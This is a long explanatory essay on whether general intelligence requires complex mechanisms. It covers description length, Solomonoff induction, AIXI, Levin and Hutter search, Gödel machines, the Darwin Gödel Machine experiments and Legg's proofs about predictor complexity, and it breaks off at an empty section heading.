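# Whether general intelligence requires complex underlying mechanisms

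## The question and the different meanings of complexity

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems or reach goals across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it to a considerable degree, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it can only do arithmetic. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy have long disagreed about what internal mechanisms a system needs for this ability. Some think a few simple principles could be enough, perhaps even one short algorithm (a step-by-step procedure). Others think it requires a large and varied collection of mechanisms.

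The disagreement affects what people try to build. Someone who expects a single principle will treat each new technique as a candidate for it, while someone who expects hundreds of mechanisms will try to combine techniques. The two sides can also easily misunderstand each other, because "complex" has several meanings and a system can be complex in one sense and simple in another.

### Three positions

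Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, held the best-known version of the view that intelligence needs variety. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He pictured the mind as a society of many processes that challenge one another and negotiate. One reason was that a mind with many methods can switch to another when one fails. Another, which he shared with his collaborator Seymour Papert, was that different tasks require fundamentally different mechanisms, according to the Academy of Achievement's profile of Minsky. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) reports that Minsky declined to look for a universal method of inference or an all-purpose way of representing knowledge. In an interview for Web of Stories,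 he complained that by the 1980s many institutions were looking for three principles to guide learning, "rather than three or four hundred".

In *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky (1990) used the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book" as an example. He suggested that a listener forms a picture of the scene, a sense of the postures and touch involved, a script for how giving normally goes, and a set of default assumptions about Jack, Mary and the book. He doubted that one kind of representation could serve all these purposes, and he urged his colleagues to use biology rather than physics as their model.

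In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, reached a similar conclusion, calling intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". Minsky stressed that a mind has alternatives when a part fails, whereas Yudkowsky stressed how much the parts depend on each other. He compared this to the human body's dependence on the heart, without which a person stops functioning altogether rather than becoming less efficient. He used the phrase "physics envy" for the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence, and he blamed this hope for much of AI's history of overpromising. But he thought that intelligence needs specific complexity, and that adding more for its own sake is worse than useless.

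In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen warned against ruling out a simple explanation of intelligence merely because brains look complicated. Stars, comets and planets seemed to move in unrelated ways until Newton explained them all with one theory of gravitation. Nielsen accepted that explaining intelligence might instead require a large number of fundamentally distinct mechanisms. He weighed some biological evidence, including an estimate of how much genetic information separates human brains from those of chimpanzees, and found nothing strong enough to decide the question.

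Nielsen admitted to a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists try new things and so discover more. He acknowledged that this is a reason to work as though the claim were true rather than a reason to believe it. He did not expect anyone to find a program for general intelligence of under a thousand lines, and he concluded that the field would need many simple, powerful ideas. This is fairly close to Minsky's view, since Minsky's processes were also individually simple, and whether the two men disagree depends on how one measures complexity.

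### Description length, distinct mechanisms and running cost

One thing to count is description length, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity after Andrey Kolmogorov. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or behaviour. In symbols, for a fixed programming language U,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the number of bits in the program p, and U(p) is what p prints when a computer runs it. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, since "print 0 a million times" is already a complete recipe for it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a description length of about a million bits, because it has no pattern for a shorter program to exploit. Switching to another programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

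Complexity can also mean the number of distinct mechanisms in a system, each of which needs its own explanation. This is closer to what most people picture when they hear the word "complex". Minsky's three or four hundred principles are a count of this kind. In a later essay, *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described this picture as one of wheels and gears and warned readers not to confuse it with the mathematical notion. There is no agreed formula for the count, and two engineers could divide the same machine into parts differently.

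A program's resource use is the time and memory it needs to run, as opposed to its length. Description length does not depend on resource use. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, even if that program would take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

These measures can give very different results for a program that draws a fractal. The Mandelbrot set, one of Yudkowsky's examples, is a shape in the plane that shows new swirls at every magnification. To draw it, a program takes each point of the plane as a complex number c, starts with z = 0, and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. The program colours the point black if z stays small and white if z grows towards infinity. A programmer can write this in about a dozen lines.

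Suppose the picture is a thousand points wide and a thousand high, and the program allows up to a thousand repetitions at each point. The picture looks endlessly intricate, and drawing it can take a lot of computation, up to a billion repetitions for the million points. Yet its description length is at most that of the dozen-line program, only a few thousand bits, and the program has hardly more than one mechanism, consisting of a formula and a test for whether z has escaped.

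Other programs combine the measures differently. A program that prints a stored list of a million coin flips must be about a million bits long, but it has only one mechanism (copying) and finishes almost immediately. A tax calculator with a separate rule for every allowance has many mechanisms, is moderately long and needs almost no computation to run.

Counterintuitively, a part can also have a greater description length than the whole. A program that prints one particular swirl from deep inside the Mandelbrot set needs the swirl's coordinates as well as the formula, and the coordinates may take up more bits than the rest of the program. Yudkowsky similarly observes that the laws of physics might fit on a sheet of paper, but that picking out the Earth from everything they give rise to would take an enormous amount of extra information.

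### The written program and the learned state

Before applying any of these measures, one has to specify whether to measure the program alone or the program together with the data it receives. A contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* put this problem as "Complexity of what". An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, has a fixed description length, but it can imitate a program of any description length because the data supplies the extra complexity.

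In a system that learns, the written program is what designers or genes specify before learning begins, and the learned state is what the system acquires from data or experience. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its learned state consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to set the strength of each connection.

DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero illustrates the distinction. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network with no handcrafted features, and it learned by playing against itself, without human examples. It reached a superhuman level in three days and was the strongest version up to that time. The written program had become simpler while the play improved, and the system's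 knowledge of Go was stored in its weights. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his position in a long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that a system's basic design matters a great deal compared with accumulated knowledge of each domain. He also said that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and a closed game with fixed rules is a limited guide to systems that must handle situations outside such games.

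Those weights may have a short description even though they fill a large file. A program that learns only from playing against itself takes in nothing from outside except random numbers. Anyone who had the training program and the short "seed" from which a computer generates those numbers could, in principle, reproduce the weights. *Complexity and Intelligence* states the general rule that a closed system without a source of true randomness cannot increase its own description length, however much internal machinery it builds. A language model, a network that learns to predict human text, differs because the text can bring in information that the written program never contained.

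Given this distinction, some claims that seem opposed are compatible. The essayist Gwern, quoted in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, has described the "scaling hypothesis" as the view that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a very large scale. *Some arguments against strong scaling* raises the possibility that a language model learns a very large set of simple heuristics, which are rules that guide a search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. Gwern's claim is mostly about the written program, while the heuristics would be in the learned state, so one system could fit both descriptions.

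Minsky's position covers both inherited and acquired complexity. His list of the sources of human diversity includes instinctive "protominds" and machinery that evolved in fish and reptiles, which people inherit, as well as language, culture and the many methods each person learns for reaching a goal. A reader could accept all the acquired sources and still believe that a simple learner picked them up. Yudkowsky's 2002 claim is harder to reconcile with that belief. He held that even a primitive AI would need the right set of subsystems at the start, and he added that by "primitive" he did not mean architecturally simple.

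### Formal systems, proof search and incompleteness

Much of the case for complexity draws on systems that reason by deduction, which means reaching conclusions that must be true if the starting assumptions are true. Logicians study deduction using formal systems, which consist of axioms (statements one may assume) and mechanical rules for building proofs from them.

A toy system can have one axiom, the string A, and two rules, which allow adding a B to the end of a string or doubling the string. ABAB can be proved by adding a B to A to get AB, then doubling AB.

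1. A (axiom)
2. AB (from line 1, by adding B)
3. ABAB (from line 2, by doubling)

You can check this without knowing what the letters mean. Mathematicians' systems use logical formulas instead of strings of As and Bs, but checking a proof is mechanical in the same way.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Proof search means looking through possible derivations in a formal system for one that ends in the wanted statement. The toy system allows two first steps, giving AB and AA, and four derivations after two steps, one of which ends in ABAB. After twenty steps there are over a million. A program that tries them all can be very short, but its running time doubles with every step. A programmer might therefore add a heuristic, such as trying the doubling rule first when the wanted string is long, which will often save time but sometimes waste it.

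Some statements remain out of reach however long the search goes on. Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931 with his first incompleteness theorem, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936 to the following form. Take any formal system that never proves both a statement and its negation, whose axioms and rules a computer program can list, and which is strong enough for elementary arithmetic. There is then a statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor refute. (The theorem does not apply to the toy system, which has no means of expressing arithmetic.)

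### The argument in premise form

With these terms defined, the argument from reasoning systems to complicated minds looks like this:

1. Systems that reason well, such as theorem provers and strong search programs, are complex, and simple ones are weak or provably limited.
2. General intelligence includes reasoning of this kind.
3. So general intelligence needs complex underlying mechanisms.

One can accept the conclusion without accepting the argument, as Yudkowsky did in 2002. He believed that minds are complex but thought theorem proving was a rather simple technique. He counted it, along with search trees, among the traditional tools that programmers can build without a store of pre-existing complexity, and he did not regard such tools as substitutes for intelligence.

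Premise 1 could be false if some short program that has already been written reasons well when given enough time or data. It could also be true under only one measure of complexity. Theorem provers, for example, may be long because their programmers wanted speed, in which case a computer with unlimited time could manage with much less code. The part about provable limits needs separate support, because Gödel's theorem sets no condition on the number of axioms. Anyone who cites it here has to explain how it relates to complexity.

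Premise 2 depends on how much of general intelligence is formal reasoning. Minsky thought that human common sense rests more on analogies and approximations than on precise formal procedures. If he was right, theorem provers may be a poor sample for drawing conclusions about minds. People can construct formal proofs, but they may rely on a skill they learned late and use slowly, or on help from paper and software. Premise 2 would then be true of what a general intelligence can do but would provide little evidence about the mechanisms it started with.

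Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if "complex" keeps one meaning throughout. A premise about the number of mechanisms in existing provers does not support a conclusion about description length. A complex learned state also does not imply that the written program that acquired it is complex. If the measure is description length, a whole can be simpler than one of its parts, so a mind can be simpler than the complicated reasoning it includes. Finally, "needs" in the conclusion covers every system that anyone could build. A survey of existing systems cannot establish that without a proof, or at least some account of why simpler designs would have to fail.

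## Short programs that can solve any well-defined problem by search

Several short programs can, in theory, solve an enormous range of problems by trying every possible program, or every possible proof, in a systematic order. They are the strongest theoretical evidence that simple mechanisms are enough for general intelligence, because each can be described in a page or two and mathematicians have proved theorems about what they can do. Their weakness is that they need a great deal of computation to run.

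### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of description length, published a general method of prediction in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. In symbols,

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the number of bits in p. This is the probability that a computer will print something starting with x if coin flips supply its program. Coin flips produce a particular 10-bit program once in about a thousand tries and a particular 20-bit program once in about a million, so the shorter one gets a thousand times the weight. To find the probability that the next symbol is 1, divide ξ(x followed by 1) by ξ(x).

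If x is 01010101, a program that repeats "01" forever is shorter than one that prints the same eight symbols and then does something else. Most of the weight therefore goes to 0 as the next symbol.

The method works on any sequence that a program can generate. Marcus Hutter shows this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) by defining the error at each step as 1 minus the probability that the method gave to the correct symbol. The sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 (about 0.35) times the sequence's description length in bits. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit description, the sum is at most about 350, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

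Nobody can compute ξ exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and some programs run forever without printing it. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify the programs that never finish. A computer can keep running more programs for longer and adding the weights of those that print x, but nobody can tell how close the total is to the true value.

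Hutter's AIXI extends the method from prediction to action. In each cycle the agent performs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program q and discards every q that conflicts with what has happened so far. It then chooses the policy p (a rule for acting) with the highest weighted reward:

p* = argmax over p of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), summed over the remaining programs q.

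Here V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q between now and some fixed future cycle, and "argmax" means the p that makes the sum largest. AIXI performs the next action of p*, observes the result and repeats the calculation. Like Solomonoff's method, it is uncomputable because the sum includes programs that may never produce an output.

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but presented this as a claim he expected to be true, not a theorem. He noted that error bounds as strong as those for prediction cannot hold for agents, because an agent's early mistakes may be irreversible. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) derives a measure of machine intelligence from an ordering of agents that ranks AIXI highest. But the ordering uses the same weights as AIXI, so this ranking follows from the definition and is not independent evidence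 for Hutter's claim.

An uncomputable formula also isn't a program that anyone can run. The case for simple mechanisms therefore depends on the computable versions.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin published the earliest of these in 1973. His method applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It has three steps:

1. Run all possible programs in parallel, giving each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time.
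2. Whenever a program prints something, check whether it solves the problem.
3. Stop at the first answer that passes.

If a program p solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^ℓ(p) times as long as running p and checking its answer, where ℓ(p) is the length of p. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program for that problem, apart from a constant multiplier.

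However, the multiplier is huge. Suppose the solution is a 100-bit program, about the length of twelve characters of text, that runs for a million steps. The search gives it one step in every 2^100, or about 10^30, so finding the answer takes about 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second could run the program directly in a trillionth of a second, but the search would take some 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

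Each extra bit of program length doubles the search time. A program of about 400 characters would already slow the search by a factor of 10^1000, and *Gödel Machines* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) puts the typical slowdown far above that.

### Hutter's search through proofs

Levin search also doesn't help when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a program that avoids this restriction and replaces the huge multiplier with 5. The user specifies the problem formally, for instance by supplying a slow program that solves it. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching the space of all proofs instead of the space of all programs.

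Hutter's algorithm runs three processes at once:

- **A** gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in a formal system. When it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same answers as p*, within a time limit t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list.
- **B** gets another 10% and works out what each listed time limit comes to for the actual input x. It divides its time among them in the same way as Levin search and keeps track of the program with the lowest limit.
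- **C** gets the remaining 80% and runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one of them finishes.

For every program p that provably solves the problem within a provable time limit t_p(x), the algorithm's total running time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p(x)) + c_p,

where time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to calculate the limit itself. The constants come from the way the three processes share the computer:

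- **The factor 5** comes from C. Its final attempt may have a step limit of up to twice t_p(x), and its earlier attempts can together add as much again. That makes 4 · t_p(x) steps, and because C has only 80% of the computer, they take 5 · t_p(x) of total time.
- **d_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(p) + ℓ(t_p))** is the cost of B's Levin-style search, and depends on the combined length of the program and its time limit.
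- **c_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(proof) + 1) · O(ℓ(proof)²)** is the cost to A of checking every proof up to the length of the one it needs. Checking a single proof takes time proportional to the square of its length, which accounts for the last factor.

The 40 in both formulas is 10 times 4. The 10 is there because A and B each get a tenth of the computing power, and the 4 accounts for the time that C may spend on slower programs before it reaches p.

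Hutter illustrated the result with matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. Nobody knows whether there is a method that takes a number of steps proportional to n² log n. If there is, and its correctness and speed can be proved, then Hutter's algorithm is already within a factor of 5 of its speed for large enough tables.

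Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter avoids this difficulty by considering only provably correct programs.

A second theorem in the same paper uses the shortest program that provably solves a problem as the p* in Hutter's algorithm. The combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program, and the time bound still applies. So a programmer never needs a long program to get the best possible growth in running time, and extra length can save only a finite number of steps.

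That finite number can be enormous. If the required proof is 1,000 bits long, c_p is close to 10^303 even without the time needed to check each proof. Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

### AIXItl and the Gödel machine

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI. The user sets a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per cycle and a maximum proof length. Each candidate program must output an action and an estimate of future reward.

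During a setup phase, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to the maximum length. It keeps only programs no longer than l for which it finds a proof that their reward estimates never exceed their expected reward under AIXI's weights. Then, in every cycle, it runs each remaining program for up to t steps and performs the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits, as judged by the estimates. Setup takes time proportional to 2^m · m², where m is the maximum proof length, and each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l · t. AIXItl itself is tiny. It consists of a fixed piece of code plus the three limits, so its length grows only with their logarithms. Raising l from a thousand bits to a billion adds about 20 bits. The candidate programs can then contain as much specific machinery as Minsky or Yudkowsky thought a mind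 needs, without anyone having to write it.

Hutter concluded that if any program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, if it is given more time by a very large constant factor. But AIXItl can use such a program only if there is a short proof that the program does not overestimate its expected reward. Computable universal methods have other limits, the most relevant of which is Legg's lower bound on the complexity of powerful predictors, covered in the next section.

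Schmidhuber objected that the search procedures of Levin and Hutter are "hardwired", so their enormous constant overheads never shrink. His Gödel machine can rewrite its own search procedure. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its goal, what its designers know about the environment, and its own initial code. The proof searcher looks for a program and a proof that switching to it now will achieve more of the goal than leaving the current code unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

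Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, a machine like this won't take the first small improvement it finds and miss a better one. Leaving the code unchanged means continuing to search, so the machine must prove that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the search would find later.

The machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Some of the proofs it needs may not exist, because of Gödel's theorem, and it lacks the time and memory to find many others. Schmidhuber replied that humans cannot do much either when there is no proof that a change is useful. He assumed that good changes to a program usually come with proofs, but programmers routinely improve software by testing it.

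### The objection that these programs are useless

Critics can reply that all of these programs are short but useless, and even people who like the approach accept much of this. Warren Smith (2006) independently arrived at a construction similar to Hutter's in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, and said that the obvious ways to implement it are useless in practice because of "enormous constants of inefficiency".

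The objection is about how much computation these programs need, but the original claim was about what intelligence requires. If that claim means that every general problem solver must have a long description, then Levin search and Hutter's algorithm are counterexamples for the problems they cover, and AIXItl is a counterexample for agents within its limits, no matter how slowly all three run.

This reply is correct, but these theorems do not show that a short program can act intelligently in a practical amount of time, which is usually what people mean when they say that general intelligence needs complex mechanisms. Hutter's theorem about short programs does not show this either, because it describes how running time grows as inputs get ever larger, and a real problem has a fixed size. It is therefore a separate question whether practical systems must be complicated because search takes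 so long.

Hutter similarly rejected, in theory, the view that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas to capture, but he agreed that in practice designers should build in special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them. He also raised the possibility that evolution has stored the results of an enormous computation in our genes. If so, a simple algorithm without those results might take far too long to reach intelligence.

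Supporters can also point out that the constants are not fixed. Hutter noted that researchers had used versions of Levin search on difficult machine-learning problems, and suggested that better theorem provers could make his own algorithm more practical. But a better theorem prover is more complicated software, so speeding up the algorithm this way gives up some of the simplicity that made the example interesting.

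### The objection that universal search is an ensemble

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a LessWrong essay, objects that AIXI and its approximations are not compact, even if they have short descriptions. It defines general intelligence as compact if a single method can efficiently solve real-world problems across domains without being a combination of many narrow methods. The alternative is the ensemble hypothesis, on which general intelligence works by selecting, generating and combining narrow methods.

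AIXItl chooses among up to 2^l programs, and the one it selects for chess may be useless for driving a car. An observer might reasonably say that specialized programs solve all the problems and that the short program only selects which one to use.

Levin search does not need to store specialists, because it can generate every program by counting through strings of bits. Its written program needs only a way to list programs, a schedule for running them and a test for their answers. As with the Mandelbrot set, the variety appears when the program runs. The essay allows an ensemble to generate its narrow methods "on the fly", so a system can be an ensemble and still have very few mechanisms in its written program.

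Some of the programs that universal search runs are themselves general. Hutter pointed out that one simple version of universal search runs a more sophisticated version as one of its programs, so the simple version is slower by at most a constant factor. The programs also include every general learning algorithm that anyone will ever write. The first program to find a solution might be specialized for some problems and, for others, a general learner that has learned what it needs from the data.

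Whether universal search counts as simple depends on whether one counts the mechanisms in the written program or the programs it runs. I think the ensemble objection refutes the claim that a single method solves every problem at run time, but not the claim that a designer can write a general problem solver without writing the specialists. The essay also requires general intelligence to be efficient, and universal search fails that requirement whether or not it is an ensemble.

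### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that rewrites itself as the Gödel machine does, but without first proving that each change is beneficial. They argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. An extra testing tool, for example, might help one programming agent and confuse another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

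The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the Gödel machine's idea of a system that edits its own code, including the code it uses for editing, but it judges changes by their scores on programming benchmarks instead of by proofs. It also keeps an archive of past versions instead of only the current one, because a system that relies on test results can get stuck on a change that scores well but doesn't lead to further improvements.

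The experiment began with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examined logs of its own test performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

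On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains soon tapered off in a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications. In another run, which had no archive and always modified the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder.

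The improvements also transferred to a different language model and a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, compared with 14.2% for the original. This suggests that it had not merely adapted to one test's quirks, although both benchmarks measure programming and provide little evidence about other domains.

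Dropping proofs made self-improvement practical, but it removed Schmidhuber's guarantee that each change is the best available. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine can also rewrite less of itself than the original design could, since it cannot change its language model or the procedure that manages the archive. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), one of them, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications.

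These results are not a practical success for short programs. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, even though the system tried only 80 new agents. Levin search would have had to go through astronomical numbers of programs, most of them nonsense. The system could try so few because a language model proposed the changes, drawing on a very large learned state acquired from human text and code. The changes also made the agent more elaborate, adding finer editing tools, repeated attempts at a task and a step for comparing the results.

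## A proof that powerful predictors must be complex

Universal search programs are short but slow. A theorem that Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) seems to rule out keeping a powerful program short by letting it run longer. It shows that a powerful prediction program must be long, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Legg was asking whether a computable method could replace Solomonoff induction and stay nearly as simple and general. He proved his results for prediction but argued that they also apply to agents, because an agent that acts to gain future rewards has to predict them.

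### What it means to learn a sequence

Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor reads the bits so far and outputs a guess at the next one, and it must always produce a guess eventually. A predictor p *can learn to predict* a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is some number m such that

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

In other words, p makes only finitely many mistakes. This standard is lenient, since p may take a billion years to make each guess and get most of the first trillion bits wrong, and nobody has to know when it has made its last mistake.

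By this standard, a simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million coin flips followed by 0s forever takes about a million bits to describe, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it after about half a million mistakes. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, however irregular the block is. Any sequence that a program can generate has a predictor about as long as the shortest such program, since the predictor can run that program and read off the next bit.

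### The diagonal argument

No single predictor can learn all of these sequences. Given any predictor p, one can build a sequence by always choosing the opposite of p's guess:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

Suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | More common bit | Guess | Actual next bit |
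|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern continues forever, so p is wrong at every step of 101010…, which is one of the simplest sequences there is.

A programmer could patch p so that it continues an alternating pattern whenever it has seen at least two bits and all of them alternate. The patched predictor learns 101010…, but the same construction now gives 1001101010…, and the patched predictor gets every bit of that wrong. Each further patch leads to another sequence that the new predictor gets entirely wrong.

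The new sequence is also not much more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs a copy of p and a few fixed instructions for running p and reversing its answer. If c is the length of those instructions, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where ω is the sequence that defeats p. The value of c is the same for every predictor.

Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor p. If p uses coin flips, the generating program can estimate how likely p is to guess 0 or 1 for the next bit and then print the less likely value. The chance that p is right therefore never rises noticeably above one half.

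Philosophers knew a version of this argument long before Legg. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) describes how Hilary Putnam used it against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a logic to measure how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam thought that an ideal method should be computable and eventually recognize any computable pattern, and he showed that no method can meet both requirements. He took this to rule out a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Carnap answered that his system was provisional and covered only simple languages, and that he had never claimed a machine could invent scientific theories.

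Putnam preferred a method that tests the hypotheses people actually propose and uses the first one that fits the data. It will eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. The method therefore gets some of its power from whoever supplies the hypotheses.

In 1985 the statistician A. P. Dawid noted that for every forecasting system there are sequences on which its probabilities fail to match the actual frequencies, and that a system for a whole family of distributions must be more complex than a system for any one of them. Legg added an account of how complex the system must be, which Dawid had not given.

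### The lower bound and a predictor that almost meets it

Since no predictor can learn every sequence, Legg considered a more modest goal, which is to learn every sequence with a description length of at most n bits. Suppose p achieves this. The diagonal argument gives a sequence ω that p cannot learn, so ω must have a description length of more than n. Therefore

n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, which means that K(p) > n − c.

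A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long.

Legg also showed how to build a predictor that is barely longer than this minimum. It works as follows:

1. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. Store h in the predictor.
2. After reading k bits, run all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
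3. Find the first of these outputs, in some fixed order of the programs, that agrees with the k bits read so far, and guess its next bit.

Once k is large enough, the h outputs come only from programs that never stop printing, and enough bits will distinguish the right sequence from the others. Storing h takes at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. The three steps add a fixed amount of code.

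The predictor in this construction needs the extra length to store h, which it uses to determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will ever print another bit. No general procedure can determine this for every program. The thousand bits contain no grammar, physics or common sense, and the predictor that uses them has only one mechanism. Legg's theorem is therefore about description length, and it doesn't support Minsky's view that a mind needs hundreds of different mechanisms.

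Legg proved that for every n there is a single sequence, with a description length of about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. So a predictor doesn't need the extra length only because it has to cover many sequences at once. The proof uses a predictor that copies whichever valid predictor of fewer than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far, and generates a sequence that makes this copying predictor wrong at every step. The predictor being copied is therefore also wrong at every step, so every valid predictor shorter than n bits makes infinitely many mistakes.

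### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg's next theorem implies that for each formal system, when n is large enough, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits, even if it does.

The proof uses a program s that searches through all proofs in the system. When s finds a proof that a specific predictor p learns every sequence of up to n bits, it prints p and stops. The program contains the axioms, the rules, the search instructions and the number n. Only n varies, and writing it down takes little more than log₂ n bits.

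Suppose the fixed parts of s take 900 bits and n is 2,000. Writing down n takes about 20 bits, so s is about 920 bits long. If s ever printed a predictor, s would be a 920-bit description of it. But the lower bound requires such a predictor to have a description length of about 2,000 bits, so s never finds a proof.

Legg modelled this argument on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. He estimated that the limit for reasonable formal systems is of the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. He stated the theorem for consistent systems, but the proof also assumes that the system never proves a false statement of this kind.

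The powerful predictors still exist. Anyone who put the correct value of h into the three-step construction would have one, but could not prove that the value was correct. Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine later made a similar move from proofs to tests, for practical reasons.

However, the theorem covers only one very demanding property. People can still prove weaker guarantees about predictors, and Legg proved an important one himself.

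### Why most sequences need only a short predictor

The guarantee comes from a lemma in the same paper, about sequences that are not too expensive to compute. Consider a predictor that does the following after reading n bits:

1. Run every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. Keep the outputs that are at least n + 1 bits long and agree with the n bits read so far.
3. Guess the next bit of the first such output in a fixed order, or guess 1 if there are none.

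This predictor is short, and its length doesn't depend on the sequence. Yet it learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. If that program is a million bits long, the predictor has to read at least a million bits before trying it, which Legg's standard allows.

So only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require long predictors. Any program for such a sequence must take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth bit, for infinitely many values of n. At the 300th bit, 2^n is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg noted that a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work. The predictor for that limit is also short, so the sequences it fails to predict are even slower to compute.

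The lemma also explains how AIXItl can be so short without contradicting the theorem. Generating a sequence that defeated AIXItl's predictions would require running AIXItl itself, which takes far longer than the time limit AIXItl sets for each candidate program.

Whether the theorem matters for intelligence therefore depends on whether minds have to predict extremely slow sequences. It is hard to think of a reason why they would. If a computer can simulate the processes behind a stream of observations, even very inefficiently, then the stream probably falls within one of Legg's computable limits. (Real observations also contain noise, which the lemma does not cover because Legg considers only sequences that a program generates exactly.)

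Legg, Poland and Zeugmann repeated the lower bound and the unprovability theorem in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008), but left out the lemma. They concluded that no computable learner can learn all computable data. That is true, but the data a given learner fails to learn may never come up.

The same paper shows, however, that the short predictor may learn slowly. It relies on a single program at a time, whereas Solomonoff's method averages over all of them. Suppose the true explanation has a weight of 2^−20, as a 20-bit program would. The total error is then guaranteed to be at most about 14 for averaging, but about 22 million for using the single most probable explanation. Legg and colleagues note that the second limit is too pessimistic in many important cases, although some examples reach it.

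### Counting running time

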